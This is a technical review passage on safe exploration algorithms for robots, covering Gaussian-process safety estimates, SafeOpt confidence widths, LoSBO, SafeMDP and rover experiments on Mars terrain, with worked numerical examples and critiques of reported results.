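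Here Heim and colleagues wanted to show how an engineer might proceed without an accurate model. They took the covariance function from simulations of a runner whose spring was 20 percent less stiff. They argue that a wrong model is adequate for this because the covariance function expresses only qualitative properties, such as how quickly the measure changes. The prior mean is usually more sensitive to errors in the model, so they centred it on a gait close to one already known to work. The initial estimate was very conservative. After 500 samples, the agent had learned a set that was still conservative but nearly as large as the true viable set. It again failed on 8 percent of samples, about 40 in all. The agent avoided actions close to one edge of the viable set because they led to states with a low safety measure.

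The agent needed extra failures to learn the edge mentioned earlier, beyond which the foot would have to start below the ground. The simulation returned a failure for every attempt beyond this edge, so the values drop abruptly to zero there. As with the oil patch on the floor, a covariance function chosen for gradual changes fits such a drop badly. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent records a value of 1 for a pair just inside the edge. If the covariance function gives this pair a correlation of 0.9 with a pair just outside, the mean for the outside pair rises to 0.9 and its standard deviation falls to 0.44. The probability that its value exceeds a margin of 0.1 is then 97 percent, so the agent considers the pair safe even though it is certain to fail. When the agent tries it and fails, the new zero also lowers the estimates for viable pairs inside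 the edge, and later successes raise the estimates outside again. The agent needs many samples on both sides before the model can reproduce the drop.

These results show that the algorithm can recover from a poor prior and extend a conservative one. They are weaker evidence of how many failures it prevents, because the paper gives no failure rate for an agent that explores the same systems without a cautious set. The conditions were also favourable, since Heim and colleagues could compute the true sets by brute force, which made it easy to choose reasonable parameters for the Gaussian process. Choosing those parameters on a real robot is a separate problem.

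Both systems are also small. To estimate the measure of a state, the agent has to find how much of the action space passes the lenient test. With one action variable, it can check a grid of values, but with several the grid soon becomes too large, as it does for the viability kernel. Heim and colleagues expect that scaling up will require a model of the dynamics after all. Heim suggests learning one alongside the safety measure, so that the agent could predict where an action leads and compare the estimate for the state-action pair with the estimate for the predicted state. The samples from viable regions would in turn improve the model.

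### Why the probabilities are not guarantees

If the probabilities were calibrated, about nine in ten of the pairs with a probability of 0.9 would be viable. The algorithm does not ensure this. A Gaussian process normally treats its data as measurements of the unknown function, perhaps with random error. Here, all the data except the zeros after failures are the agent's own estimates. If the agent overestimates the measure of one state, it records too high a value for every action that leads there. More trials of those actions reduce the standard deviation around the wrong value, which makes the agent more confident in it.

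Old data make this worse. The table version overwrites an entry whenever the agent repeats a trial, but the Gaussian process keeps every value. In the toy example, the agent first recorded a 3 for falling at position 2, then a 0 once it knew that position 4 was unviable. After one outdated 3 and nine correct zeros, a Gaussian process that allows for a random error of 0.5 in each value and has a prior too wide to matter has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.16. It still gives a fatal action a 97 percent chance of being viable. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that old samples can interfere with newer ones, and suggest that a principled way of keeping only informative samples would improve the estimate and reduce computation.

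The normal distribution is a further approximation. A safety measure cannot be negative and is exactly zero for every unviable pair, so a suitable distribution would have no mass below zero and a positive probability at zero. Heim and colleagues use a normal distribution for convenience and treat all of its mass below zero as the probability that the pair is unviable. This works poorly for pairs where the agent has already failed. The mean at such a pair is close to 0 and the standard deviation is small. If the mean is exactly 0, half the mass lies above 0, so the model gives a known failure a 50 percent chance of being viable. If neighbouring values pull the mean up to 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance rises to 69 percent, enough to pass the lenient test at 0.6. The margin in the strict test prevents the agent from acting on this error, since the probability of exceeding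 0.1 is practically zero. But the pair still counts as viable when the agent estimates the measure of its state.

The confidence levels are therefore best understood as settings that make the agent bolder or more careful. Their changes during training are consistent with this, since a level that rises with every sample does not correspond to a fixed risk. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), by contrast, the pessimistic and optimistic sets are based on valid confidence intervals for a safety function and start from states already known to be safe. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for tuning robot controllers, also starts from parameters known to be safe, and criticizes a viability-based alternative for lacking a safety guarantee during exploration.

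A robot that learns with the method Heim and colleagues propose will occasionally fail, so its designers have to plan for failures. Heim recommends making the robot sturdy enough to survive a few failures and quick to reset, and ensuring that a fall does no unacceptable damage to people or surroundings. He also suggests that at least some of the data could come from a controlled environment where failures are tolerable.

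## Tuning a controller safely, and how wide the confidence interval must be

An engineer tuning a controller has an easier task than the agent of Heim and colleagues. Each trial run gives a score, and if that score serves as the safety function, the engineer can measure it directly, with some noise. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, note that engineers often tune on the running system, where they should try only safe parameter values, such as those that keep the system stable.

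SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, automates this search. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of an unknown function with as few experiments as possible, usually using a Gaussian process. SafeOpt's proof of safety requires much wider confidence intervals than most users have chosen.

### How SafeOpt extends the certified set

Let f(x) be the controller's performance at setting x, and h the lowest acceptable performance. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and aims never to try one where f(x) is below h. After each experiment, it computes an interval from l(x) to u(x) for every setting, centred on the Gaussian process's mean and extending a chosen number of standard deviations to each side. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals. The set of settings certified as safe therefore never shrinks,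 but a lower bound that was too high is never lowered.

The original version also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how steeply f can change. Between two settings at distance d, performance differs by at most L·d. A setting x′ joins the certified set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the controller has a single gain, h is 0, L is 2, and a gain of 1.0 is known to be safe. After a few runs, the confidence interval for performance at that gain is 0.4 to 0.8. Performance cannot fall below 0 within 0.2 of that gain, so SafeOpt certifies all gains from 0.8 to 1.2. If runs at 1.2 then give an interval of 0.5 to 0.7, it certifies gains up to 1.45.

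SafeOpt tries only settings in the certified set, which is cautious, and uses the optimistic upper bounds to choose among them. A certified setting is a candidate only if it could be the best or could help certify others. In the example, a true performance of 0.8 at the first gain would make every gain up to 1.4 safe, so another run there might enlarge the set. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval. The agent of Heim and colleagues also prefers the most uncertain cautious action, but does not check whether the result could enlarge its set.

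SafeOpt only moves outwards from certified settings, so it cannot cross an unsafe gap. If it starts below 1.6, gains between 1.6 and 2.0 are unsafe, and the best gain is 2.5, it can only find the best gain below 1.6. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the certified set eventually covers everything SafeOpt can reach, up to a chosen tolerance, and never extends beyond what SafeOpt could certify if it knew the function exactly. The proof assumes that the true function lies inside the confidence intervals.

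### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to apply the method to a real robot. They tuned the two gains that a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 uses to convert its position error and speed into a desired pitch angle. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and its score penalised errors and control effort over five seconds. They could test certified pairs of gains in any order, whereas a rover exploring terrain also needs a safe route back.

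Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as reaching a minimum score rather than avoiding a crash, reasoning that an unstable controller usually scores much worse if the trial is long enough. They also explain that the threshold cannot equal the initial controller's score, because the algorithm could then never certify neighbouring settings as safe.

They dropped the Lipschitz constant because they saw it as one more parameter to tune, and certified a setting as safe if the mean minus two standard deviations was above the threshold. The algorithm searched 10,000 combinations, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. The first flights stayed close to the initial gains of −0.4 and −0.4, later ones sampled the safe region more coarsely, and the last ones refined the best settings. None of the 30 experiments scored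 below the threshold, and the final controller responded quickly and smoothly. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the uncertainty was greatest and the controller is unstable.

If all 30 experiments had been exactly at the limit of two standard deviations, each independently safe with probability 97.7 percent, the chance of completing them without a violation would have been only about 50 percent. Most certified settings are safer than the limit, so the good result is not surprising, but a width of two standard deviations gives only a weak guarantee for the whole series.

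### How many standard deviations a proof requires

If the Gaussian process described the function correctly, a slightly wider interval would be enough. By the union bound, the total risk over 30 experiments stays below 5 percent if each has a risk below 0.17 percent, which requires an interval of about 2.9 standard deviations. But this calculation treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process, while the performance of a given drone is one fixed function. SafeOpt's proof shows that, for any fixed f that meets a smoothness condition, the intervals contain f at all settings and times with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability accounts only for measurement noise. Model uncertainty enters through the smoothness condition, which the user has to assume.

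The condition limits the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose functions are built by adding up copies of the covariance function with different centres and weights. The norm is large if f changes more sharply than expected under the covariance function. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and f drops by 1 between two settings. The norm is then at least 0.7 if the two values are uncorrelated under the prior, at least 2.2 if their correlation is 0.9, and at least 7.1 if it is 0.99.

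Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use the same theorem as the original SafeOpt paper. Their interval extends √β standard deviations to each side, with

β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ).

Here B is an upper bound on the squared norm, t is the number of measurements, and δ is the permitted probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. γ is the largest amount of information that t noisy measurements could provide about f. It grows more slowly when f is smooth, because neighbouring measurements provide mostly the same information.

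At t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 131,700 times γ. Even if γ were only 1, the interval would extend 363 standard deviations to each side. With a measurement noise of 0.1, an engineer would need more than 1,300 repeated runs to certify a setting whose performance is 1 above the threshold, and β would grow during those runs.

In their own experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2. The interval then extends 1.41 standard deviations, which gives a one-sided probability of about 92 percent at a single point and no guarantee for a whole run. They state this openly: the choice aims at safety in each iteration, because a joint guarantee makes exploration very conservative. (In the quadrotor paper, β = 2 means two full standard deviations, since β there has no square root.)

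Later theorems allow much narrower intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend one in which the number of standard deviations is

B′ + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B′ bounds the norm itself, R bounds the scale of the noise, and λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process. K is the matrix of prior covariances between the measured settings, and I is the identity matrix. If R equals √λ, the logarithm of the determinant is 20 and δ is 0.01, the second part is 5.4. A norm bound of 10 then gives a total of 15.4 standard deviations. An algorithm can work with such intervals, but almost two thirds of the width here comes from the norm bound, which the user had to assume.

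### What happens at two standard deviations

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt known to them replaces the theoretical interval width with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations. To test a width of two standard deviations, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. On average, the function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27 percent of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the intervals must have failed very often for some and rarely for others.

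A function can leave its confidence interval without causing an unsafe experiment, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. The table summarises 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. The last column gives the function's value at the setting chosen at the end, on a scale where the threshold is 0 and the function's maximum is 100 percent.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
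|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (limits on slope and noise) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The average violation rates greatly understate the risk on some functions. The theorem's intended limit of 1 percent applies to each function separately, and with a norm bound of 2.5, the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times as high, even though the average was 0.859 percent. An engineer has only one machine and cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

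The correct bound on the norm prevented all violations, but nearly a third of the runs never started. If the interval is too wide, its lower end at the first setting is not far enough above the threshold to certify any neighbour. Doubling the bound kept two thirds of the runs from starting, so users cannot protect themselves just by assuming a very large norm. Violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues used the true norm but gave the covariance function a length scale four times too long.

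Users of fixed widths can point to experiments like the quadrotor's, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that such widths have often worked. If a machine can survive a few bad trials, its users can also widen the interval after the first one. But SafeOpt is intended for cases where even one violation is unacceptable, so its users can't find the right width by trial and error. A single successful series of trials is also weak evidence that a width is safe, because even on the worst function in the test, 71 percent of the runs at two standard deviations stayed safe.

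### Limiting the slope instead

The last row of the table shows the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It chooses experiments as SafeOpt does, but certifies settings without the Gaussian process. After measuring a performance y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If y is 0.5, E is 0.1, L is 2 and h is 0, it certifies everything within a distance of 0.2. The proof is short. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to x′.

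If both limits are correct, LoSBO is certain never to test an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process affects only which certified setting comes next, so users can adjust the width of its intervals freely. Fiedler and colleagues say they have not proved that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it does not in some unusual cases.

The zeros in the table are little evidence that an engineer could find a valid L, because in these tests LoSBO received a constant computed from the true function, with a margin of 10 percent. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a slope limit is still easier to judge than a norm, because it describes how sensitive the performance is to changes in the settings. LoSBO also requires a limit on the size of the noise, which normally distributed noise does not have.

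A limit on slope is hardest to justify near the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant at every step. The system approaches the target if the constant is 0.9999 but moves away exponentially if it is 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value in the first case and grown 22,000-fold in the second. After 350 steps, the length of the quadrotor trials, the distances are still 97 and 104 percent of the initial value. The score from a short trial therefore changes smoothly but hardly distinguishes stable settings from unstable ones. A long trial separates them clearly, but its score drops so steeply between them that a valid L would have to be enormous.

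### Estimating smoothness from data

Safe tuning requires some assumption about the unknown function. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe exploration as generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy could then be certified as safe. It assumes a known norm bound. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* instead assumes a known Lipschitz constant, arguing that this can be more intuitive to estimate from data.

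However, estimating either number is circular, because the data must come from experiments that are already safe, as Fiedler and colleagues point out. The steepest slope between any two measured settings also gives only a lower bound on L, since the function could be steeper in between. Similarly, the norm of a curve fitted to the data tends to underestimate the norm of the true function.

Tokmak and colleagues try to overestimate the norm by simulation. After each experiment, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and computes the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the highest remaining one as its bound. With their settings, they can discard nearly 80 and still claim, with 99 percent confidence, that the bound exceeds the true norm with probability 0.9. A neural network supplies a second estimate that can only raise the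 bound. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

The algorithm also computes separate bounds for small regions around the settings it has tried, so a sharp drop in performance far from those settings does not widen the intervals where the controller is operating. Smaller regions also allow finer grids, which matters because SafeOpt becomes impractical beyond about three parameters.

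In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. Tokmak and colleagues then took policies trained in six simulated tasks and changed the simulations, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. The algorithm corrected each policy by adding a constant offset to its actions, and it improved all six without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when given a small norm bound, in some cases by crashing the lander. With a large bound, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new algorithm also improved the controller for a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm in 30 safe experiments.

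The proof gives a weaker guarantee than these results might suggest. A whole run is safe with a probability of only 89 percent, which combines the probability of 0.9 for the norm with 0.99 for the noise. The proof also assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution, so their way of generating the functions amounts to a prior belief. The 200 test functions were generated by a similar random procedure, so the test provides little evidence about a controller whose performance drops abruptly in a way that the procedure rarely produces.

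In a later talk, *Bayesian optimization and scenario programming for safe control parameter tuning*, Tokmak (2026) explains how estimating the norm changes the guarantee. The original SafeOpt proof limits the risk for every function within the norm bound. With an estimated norm, the probability also averages over functions, so it cannot limit the risk for the particular function at hand. That risk can be well above average, as in the results at two standard deviations, where violations occurred in 4 percent of runs on average and 29 percent on the worst function. Tokmak also replaces the usual assumption about noise with bounds estimated from noise samples, which requires a way to generate such samples.

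*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the RKHS norm from samples. In one example, it uses the estimate to bound the error in interpolating a function from 50 data points, and checks that bound on a fine grid.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no smoothness assumptions. Its method meets its safety requirement for any constraint function, but the requirement permits a chosen, non-zero rate of violations, so the method is unsuitable for a machine that a single violation would destroy.

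## A rover on unknown terrain: places certified safe and places that may be safe

An engineer using SafeOpt can test certified settings in any order, but a rover has to drive to each place it measures. Every place it crosses on the way must also be safe, and it needs a way out afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a skier who avoids a slope, even if it is easy to ski, because it leads into a valley with no lift and the skier could not get out. They point out that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if a robot can break or get trapped.

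SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, combines the ability to return with SafeOpt's way of certifying new points. It models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states. From a given state, each action always leads to the same, known next state. The safety function must stay at or above a threshold h, but the rover does not know this function and can measure it only where it goes. SafeMDP ignores rewards and only learns which places are safe.

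### Three tests for a new cell

Let X be the cautious set, the cells of the map that the rover may already enter. SafeMDP first finds the set S of all cells that pass SafeOpt's safety test: for some cell in X, the lower confidence bound minus the slope limit L times the distance from that cell must be at least h. Two operators then account for travel:

R_reach(X) = X and all cells to which one action leads from a cell in X

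R_ret(S, X) = X and all cells in S from which one action leads into X

The rover may need several moves to return, so the algorithm applies the return operator again with its own result in place of X, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The final set contains every cell from which the rover can return to X by crossing only cells in S. A cell joins the cautious set if it is in S, in R_reach(X) and in this final return set.

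For example, the terrain might have eight cells in two rows, with A, B, C and D on top of a ledge and E, F, G and H directly below them. The rover can drive between neighbours in a row and drop from the upper row to the lower, but it can climb back only by a ramp from H to D. The safety function is the firmness of the ground minus the firmness the rover needs, so the safety threshold h is 0. The function changes by at most 0.2 between cells that are adjacent in a row or column. The cautious set is {A, B}, with lower bounds of 0.3 at A and 0.5 at B.

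| Cell | Guaranteed value | One move from A or B? | Way back through S? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 | yes | yes | joins |
| D | 0.1 | no | yes, through C | has to wait |
| E | 0.1 | yes, by dropping | no | stays out |
| F | 0.3 | yes, by dropping | no | stays out |
| G | 0.1 | no | no | stays out |
| H | −0.1 | no | not in S | stays out |

Only C joins the set of places certified safe. The ground at E and F is firm enough, but a rover that dropped to E or F would have no certified way back, because the ramp starts at H, which has not passed the safety test.

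SafeMDP chooses its next measurement from the *expanders*, the cells in the cautious set where a result at the upper end of the confidence interval would certify at least one more cell as safe. In the example, only H is not yet in S. If the upper bounds are 0.5 at A, 0.55 at B and 0.9 at C, only C is an expander, because C is two cells from H and 0.9 − 0.4 is above 0. When there are several expanders, the rover takes the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval. Choosing the widest interval gains the most from each measurement but can require long drives.

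Suppose the measurement raises the lower bound at C to 0.5. The guaranteed value at H is then 0.1, so H passes the safety test, and the whole lower row has a way back. D, E, F and G join in the next expansion, and H joins in the one after that. The way back from F leads through G, H and D, none of which the rover has visited.

The return test is stricter than viability. If E, F and G are firm, a rover could drive back and forth between them forever without harm, so they belong to the viability kernel from the start. But SafeMDP keeps the rover out of them until it has a way back, because a rover stuck there could not explore the rest of the map.

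### What the theorem guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell, and that after a finite number of measurements it has found the whole region it can safely reach, up to a tolerance ε. To make this precise, let R_ε be the set that the three tests would eventually admit if the rover knew the safety function to within ε in every cell it had already admitted. R₀ is the same set for perfect knowledge. At some point, the cautious set then satisfies

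R_ε ⊆ cautious set ⊆ R₀.

The probability applies to the whole run, so the guarantee is joint rather than per-step. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP cannot cross an unsafe gap, so R₀ excludes any safe ground beyond one.

The proof requires a starting set in which every cell is safe and safe paths connect all the cells. A single cell is enough if the rover can stay there. The proof also requires correct limits on the slope and the norm of the safety function, bounded measurement noise, and the very wide confidence intervals from the theorem behind SafeOpt. The transitions must be deterministic and known, though Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that MDPs in general are not deterministic. In their framework, the safety function is the only uncertain part of the environment.

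The number of measurements is finite but may be enormous. The guaranteed limit is the smallest t for which

t/(β·γ) ≥ C·|R₀|/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²).

|R₀| is the number of cells in R₀, σ is the noise, and β and γ are the interval parameter and the information term from the section on SafeOpt. With a noise of 0.075 and a tolerance of 0.15, the values in the experiment on Mars terrain, a region of 1,000 cells would need about 69,000 measurements even if β and γ were both 1, and the theorem makes them larger. The experiment ran for 525 iterations. The theorem therefore shows that exploration ends, but says little about how long it takes.

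### Mars: a hill and a crater

Radio signals between Earth and Mars take too long for an operator to steer a rover directly. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the Mars Science Laboratory rover can travel 20 metres before it can get new instructions, and it can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They simulated such a rover on a height map made from images taken by an orbiting camera. The map covered 120 by 70 metres, divided into cells of one square metre, and the rover could move up, down, left or right.

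Safety here depends on the move as well as the place. A move from s to s′ has the value H(s) − H(s′), where H is the height, and the threshold is −tan(25°) metres. The rover may therefore climb at most 47 centimetres per metre, while the physical limit of 30 degrees corresponds to 58 centimetres. Any descent passes this test, including a one-metre drop into a crater, which has a value of +1. The step back up has a value of −1 and fails, so only the return test keeps the rover out of the crater.

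The Gaussian process models the heights. The value of each move is the difference between two heights, so the process also gives a mean and a standard deviation for that value. Using intervals of 1.41 standard deviations, Turchetta and colleagues ran each method for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. The rover started on fairly level ground, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater it could not leave in another.

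| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| Without the return test | soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety test | crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Without expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

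The version without the safety test still checked whether the rover could return. But the transition model treats Mars as flat, so every cell appeared to have a way back. The return test works only if the safety test first removes the moves that are too steep.

The comparison shows what each part of the algorithm contributes. It is weak evidence about the probability of an unsafe move because it used one map and an interval width that the theorem does not cover. Turchetta and colleagues report that, at this map resolution, they had to tune the covariance function to get both safety and good exploration. A real rover's operators would have to choose this function before knowing how well it suited the terrain.

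### When to stop exploring

A rover sent to collect samples may not need to map all the safe ground first. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a two-phase algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"). The rover first expands the cautious set as SafeMDP does, then looks for the most rewarding policy inside it. It does not know the rewards in advance either, so it models them with a second Gaussian process.

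Wachi and Sui add an optimistic set by applying the same three tests to the upper ends of the confidence intervals. Heim and colleagues use two confidence levels for this purpose, whereas Wachi and Sui get both sets from the two ends of one interval.

To decide when to stop exploring, the algorithm solves an imaginary task in which the rover may enter the entire optimistic set. The task gives each cell in the uncertain region the highest reward consistent with the data, and each cell in the cautious set the lowest. If the best policy for this task never leaves the cautious set from any cell in it, the first phase ends. The task makes leaving look as attractive as possible, so if the best policy still stays, finding more safe ground is very unlikely to improve the result.

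Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, with cells 1 and 2 in the cautious set and cell 3 in the uncertain region. Rewards lose 10 percent of their value with each step of delay, so a reward of 1 on every step is worth 10 in total. The lowest plausible rewards are 0.6 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 2, and the highest plausible reward in cell 3 is 0.8. From cell 2, moving to cell 3 and staying there is worth 8, while moving to cell 1 and staying there is worth 6. The best policy leaves the cautious set, so the rover continues to explore. If later measurements lower the highest plausible reward in cell 3 to 0.55, staying there is worth 5.5, which is less than staying in cell 1. Exploration then ends before the rover learns whether cell 3 is safe.

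This rule can keep the rover exploring for too long, because it assumes that every cell in the optimistic set will prove safe. Wachi and Sui therefore propose a variant that multiplies the value of entering a cell by the probability that the cell is safe. The variant applies this factor on every step, as if the cell's safety were redrawn each time, so it treats model uncertainty like process noise. Suppose cell 3 has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a highest plausible reward of 0.8, and cells 1 and 2 count as certainly safe. Applying the factor once would make cell 3 worth 7.2, so the rover would keep exploring. Under the variant, leaving is worth at most 5.5, less than the 6 available in cell 1, so the rover stops exploring.

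Wachi and Sui prove that with the original rule, the rover's policy is close to the best possible in the safely reachable region for all but a finite number of steps. The variant has no such proof. The risk is the same under both rules because the rover stays in the cautious set.

The experiment tested SNO-MDP on a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain with randomly generated rewards. Each score is a share of what an agent would earn if it knew all the rewards and safe cells in advance. SNO-MDP scored 0.78 with the original stopping rule and 0.81 with the variant, but only 0.49 without early stopping. SafeMDP, which does not try to collect rewards, scored 0.34. SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that pursues reward while it explores, scored 0.59. Separating exploration from reward collection therefore did better than combining them only when the rover stopped exploring early. None of the methods took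 an unsafe action, so the experiment does not show whether any is safer than the others.

### A cheaper estimate

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many take about eight times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann replace the Gaussian process in SNO-MDP with a weighted average of nearby measurements, known as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. They call the resulting algorithm CoLSafe-MDP. The estimate at a cell s is

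Σ K(s, sᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ),

where yᵢ is the measurement at cell sᵢ and K is a weight that drops to zero beyond a distance λ. The algorithm stores both sums for every cell. A new measurement changes only the sums of cells within the distance λ, so each update takes the same time however many measurements came before.

The confidence interval extends to each side of the estimate by

Lλ + (σ/κ)·√(1 + ν)·√(2 ln(2N·√(1 + ν)/δ)).

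Here σ is the scale of the noise, N is the number of cells, κ is the sum of the weights, and ν is the sum of their squares. If all weights are 1, κ and ν both equal the number of measurements within range. The second term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the first does not, because a measurement taken at a distance λ from s may differ from the true value at s by as much as Lλ, and averaging more such measurements does not remove the difference.

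The experiments use L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. On a grid of 400 cells, the interval extends 0.33 to each side after one measurement within range, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it always extends at least 0.08. On the Mars map, a cell is safe if its slope is at most 29 degrees, and the safety function is the negative tangent of the slope. On evenly sloping ground steeper than about 25.4 degrees, the remaining 0.08 keeps a cell out of the cautious set, however often the rover measures it.

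The same limit affects the reward guarantee. The proof allows the final policy to fall short of the best safe one by up to 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor and b is a chosen precision that must exceed Lλ. With b just above 0.08 and a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted shortfall is about 16, compared with a maximum possible total of 100 if the highest reward per step is 1.

The results on the Mars map, which the paper describes as a 40 by 40 grid, were as follows:

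| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The grid has only 1,600 cells, so the figure of 1,979 certified states cannot be right. About a sixth of the cells are unsafe, so at most roughly 1,330 could be certified correctly. Until this is resolved, the claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states has little support. SNO-MDP with early stopping is also designed to leave safe ground unexplored once no further reward is expected there, so its smaller cautious set is not in itself a weakness.

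SNO-MDP's one violation, against none for CoLSafe-MDP, may come from a poor fit between its model and the terrain, so it does not show that CoLSafe-MDP is safer. Murali and colleagues state that they could reproduce SNO-MDP's results only with settings different from the published ones. On Mars, they also kept the settings from their artificial test grid, whereas Wachi and Sui had modelled the terrain's elevation with a covariance function chosen for it. CoLSafe-MDP also used the value of L from the artificial grid, and its proof applies to the Mars map only if the tangent of the slope there changes by no more than 0.08 from one cell to the next. At that rate, going from level ground to a 29-degree slope would take at least seven cells.

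The saving in computing time is more convincing, because it follows from how the estimator works. In the artificial test, CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. But Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP expands its cautious set more slowly and needs more iterations. For a rover, each iteration may involve a drive across the map, which can easily take longer than the ten seconds of computing it saves. CoLSafe-MDP is better suited to a robot with a weak processor and short distances to cover.

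### When a move can go wrong

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP all assume that the rover knows exactly where each action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (2019) keeps the transitions deterministic but requires the agent to learn them. A Lipschitz limit ensures that the agent visits no unsafe state while learning. If the limit is correct, this guarantee is certain, not just probable.

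A rover that skids may end up in a cell it didn't choose, so random transitions require different travel tests. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) accept an action as part of a way back only if every possible outcome is a cell that passes the safety test and has its own way back, and at least one outcome brings the rover closer to the cautious set. The rover then returns with probability one, although it may need many attempts. It may head for a new cell only if every cell where it could end up also passes the safety test and has a way back. In the ledge example, if a rover driving from B to C sometimes slid diagonally down to G, C would have to stay out of the cautious set because G has no way back yet.

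They compared this method with one designed for deterministic transitions in 80 simulated trials on eight maps. Each move had only a 35 percent chance of reaching the intended cell and otherwise ended in one of the two cells diagonally ahead. The deterministic method could check its next intended cell and replan if it looked unsafe, but it still broke the safety limit in 65 percent of the trials. The new method reached the goal every time without a violation. Its true violation rate may still be above zero, since a method with a 3.7 percent rate would have a 5 percent chance of completing 80 trials without a violation.

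In a version for continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the return test to save computation. Each step must still pass a safety test, but the robot may get stuck. Over 425 runs per method, their method had a violation rate of 7 percent, compared with 50 percent for the deterministic method. They attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen parameters for the Gaussian process. Both versions also require the probability of every outcome to be known in advance, so they handle noise in the robot's motion but not uncertainty about how it moves.

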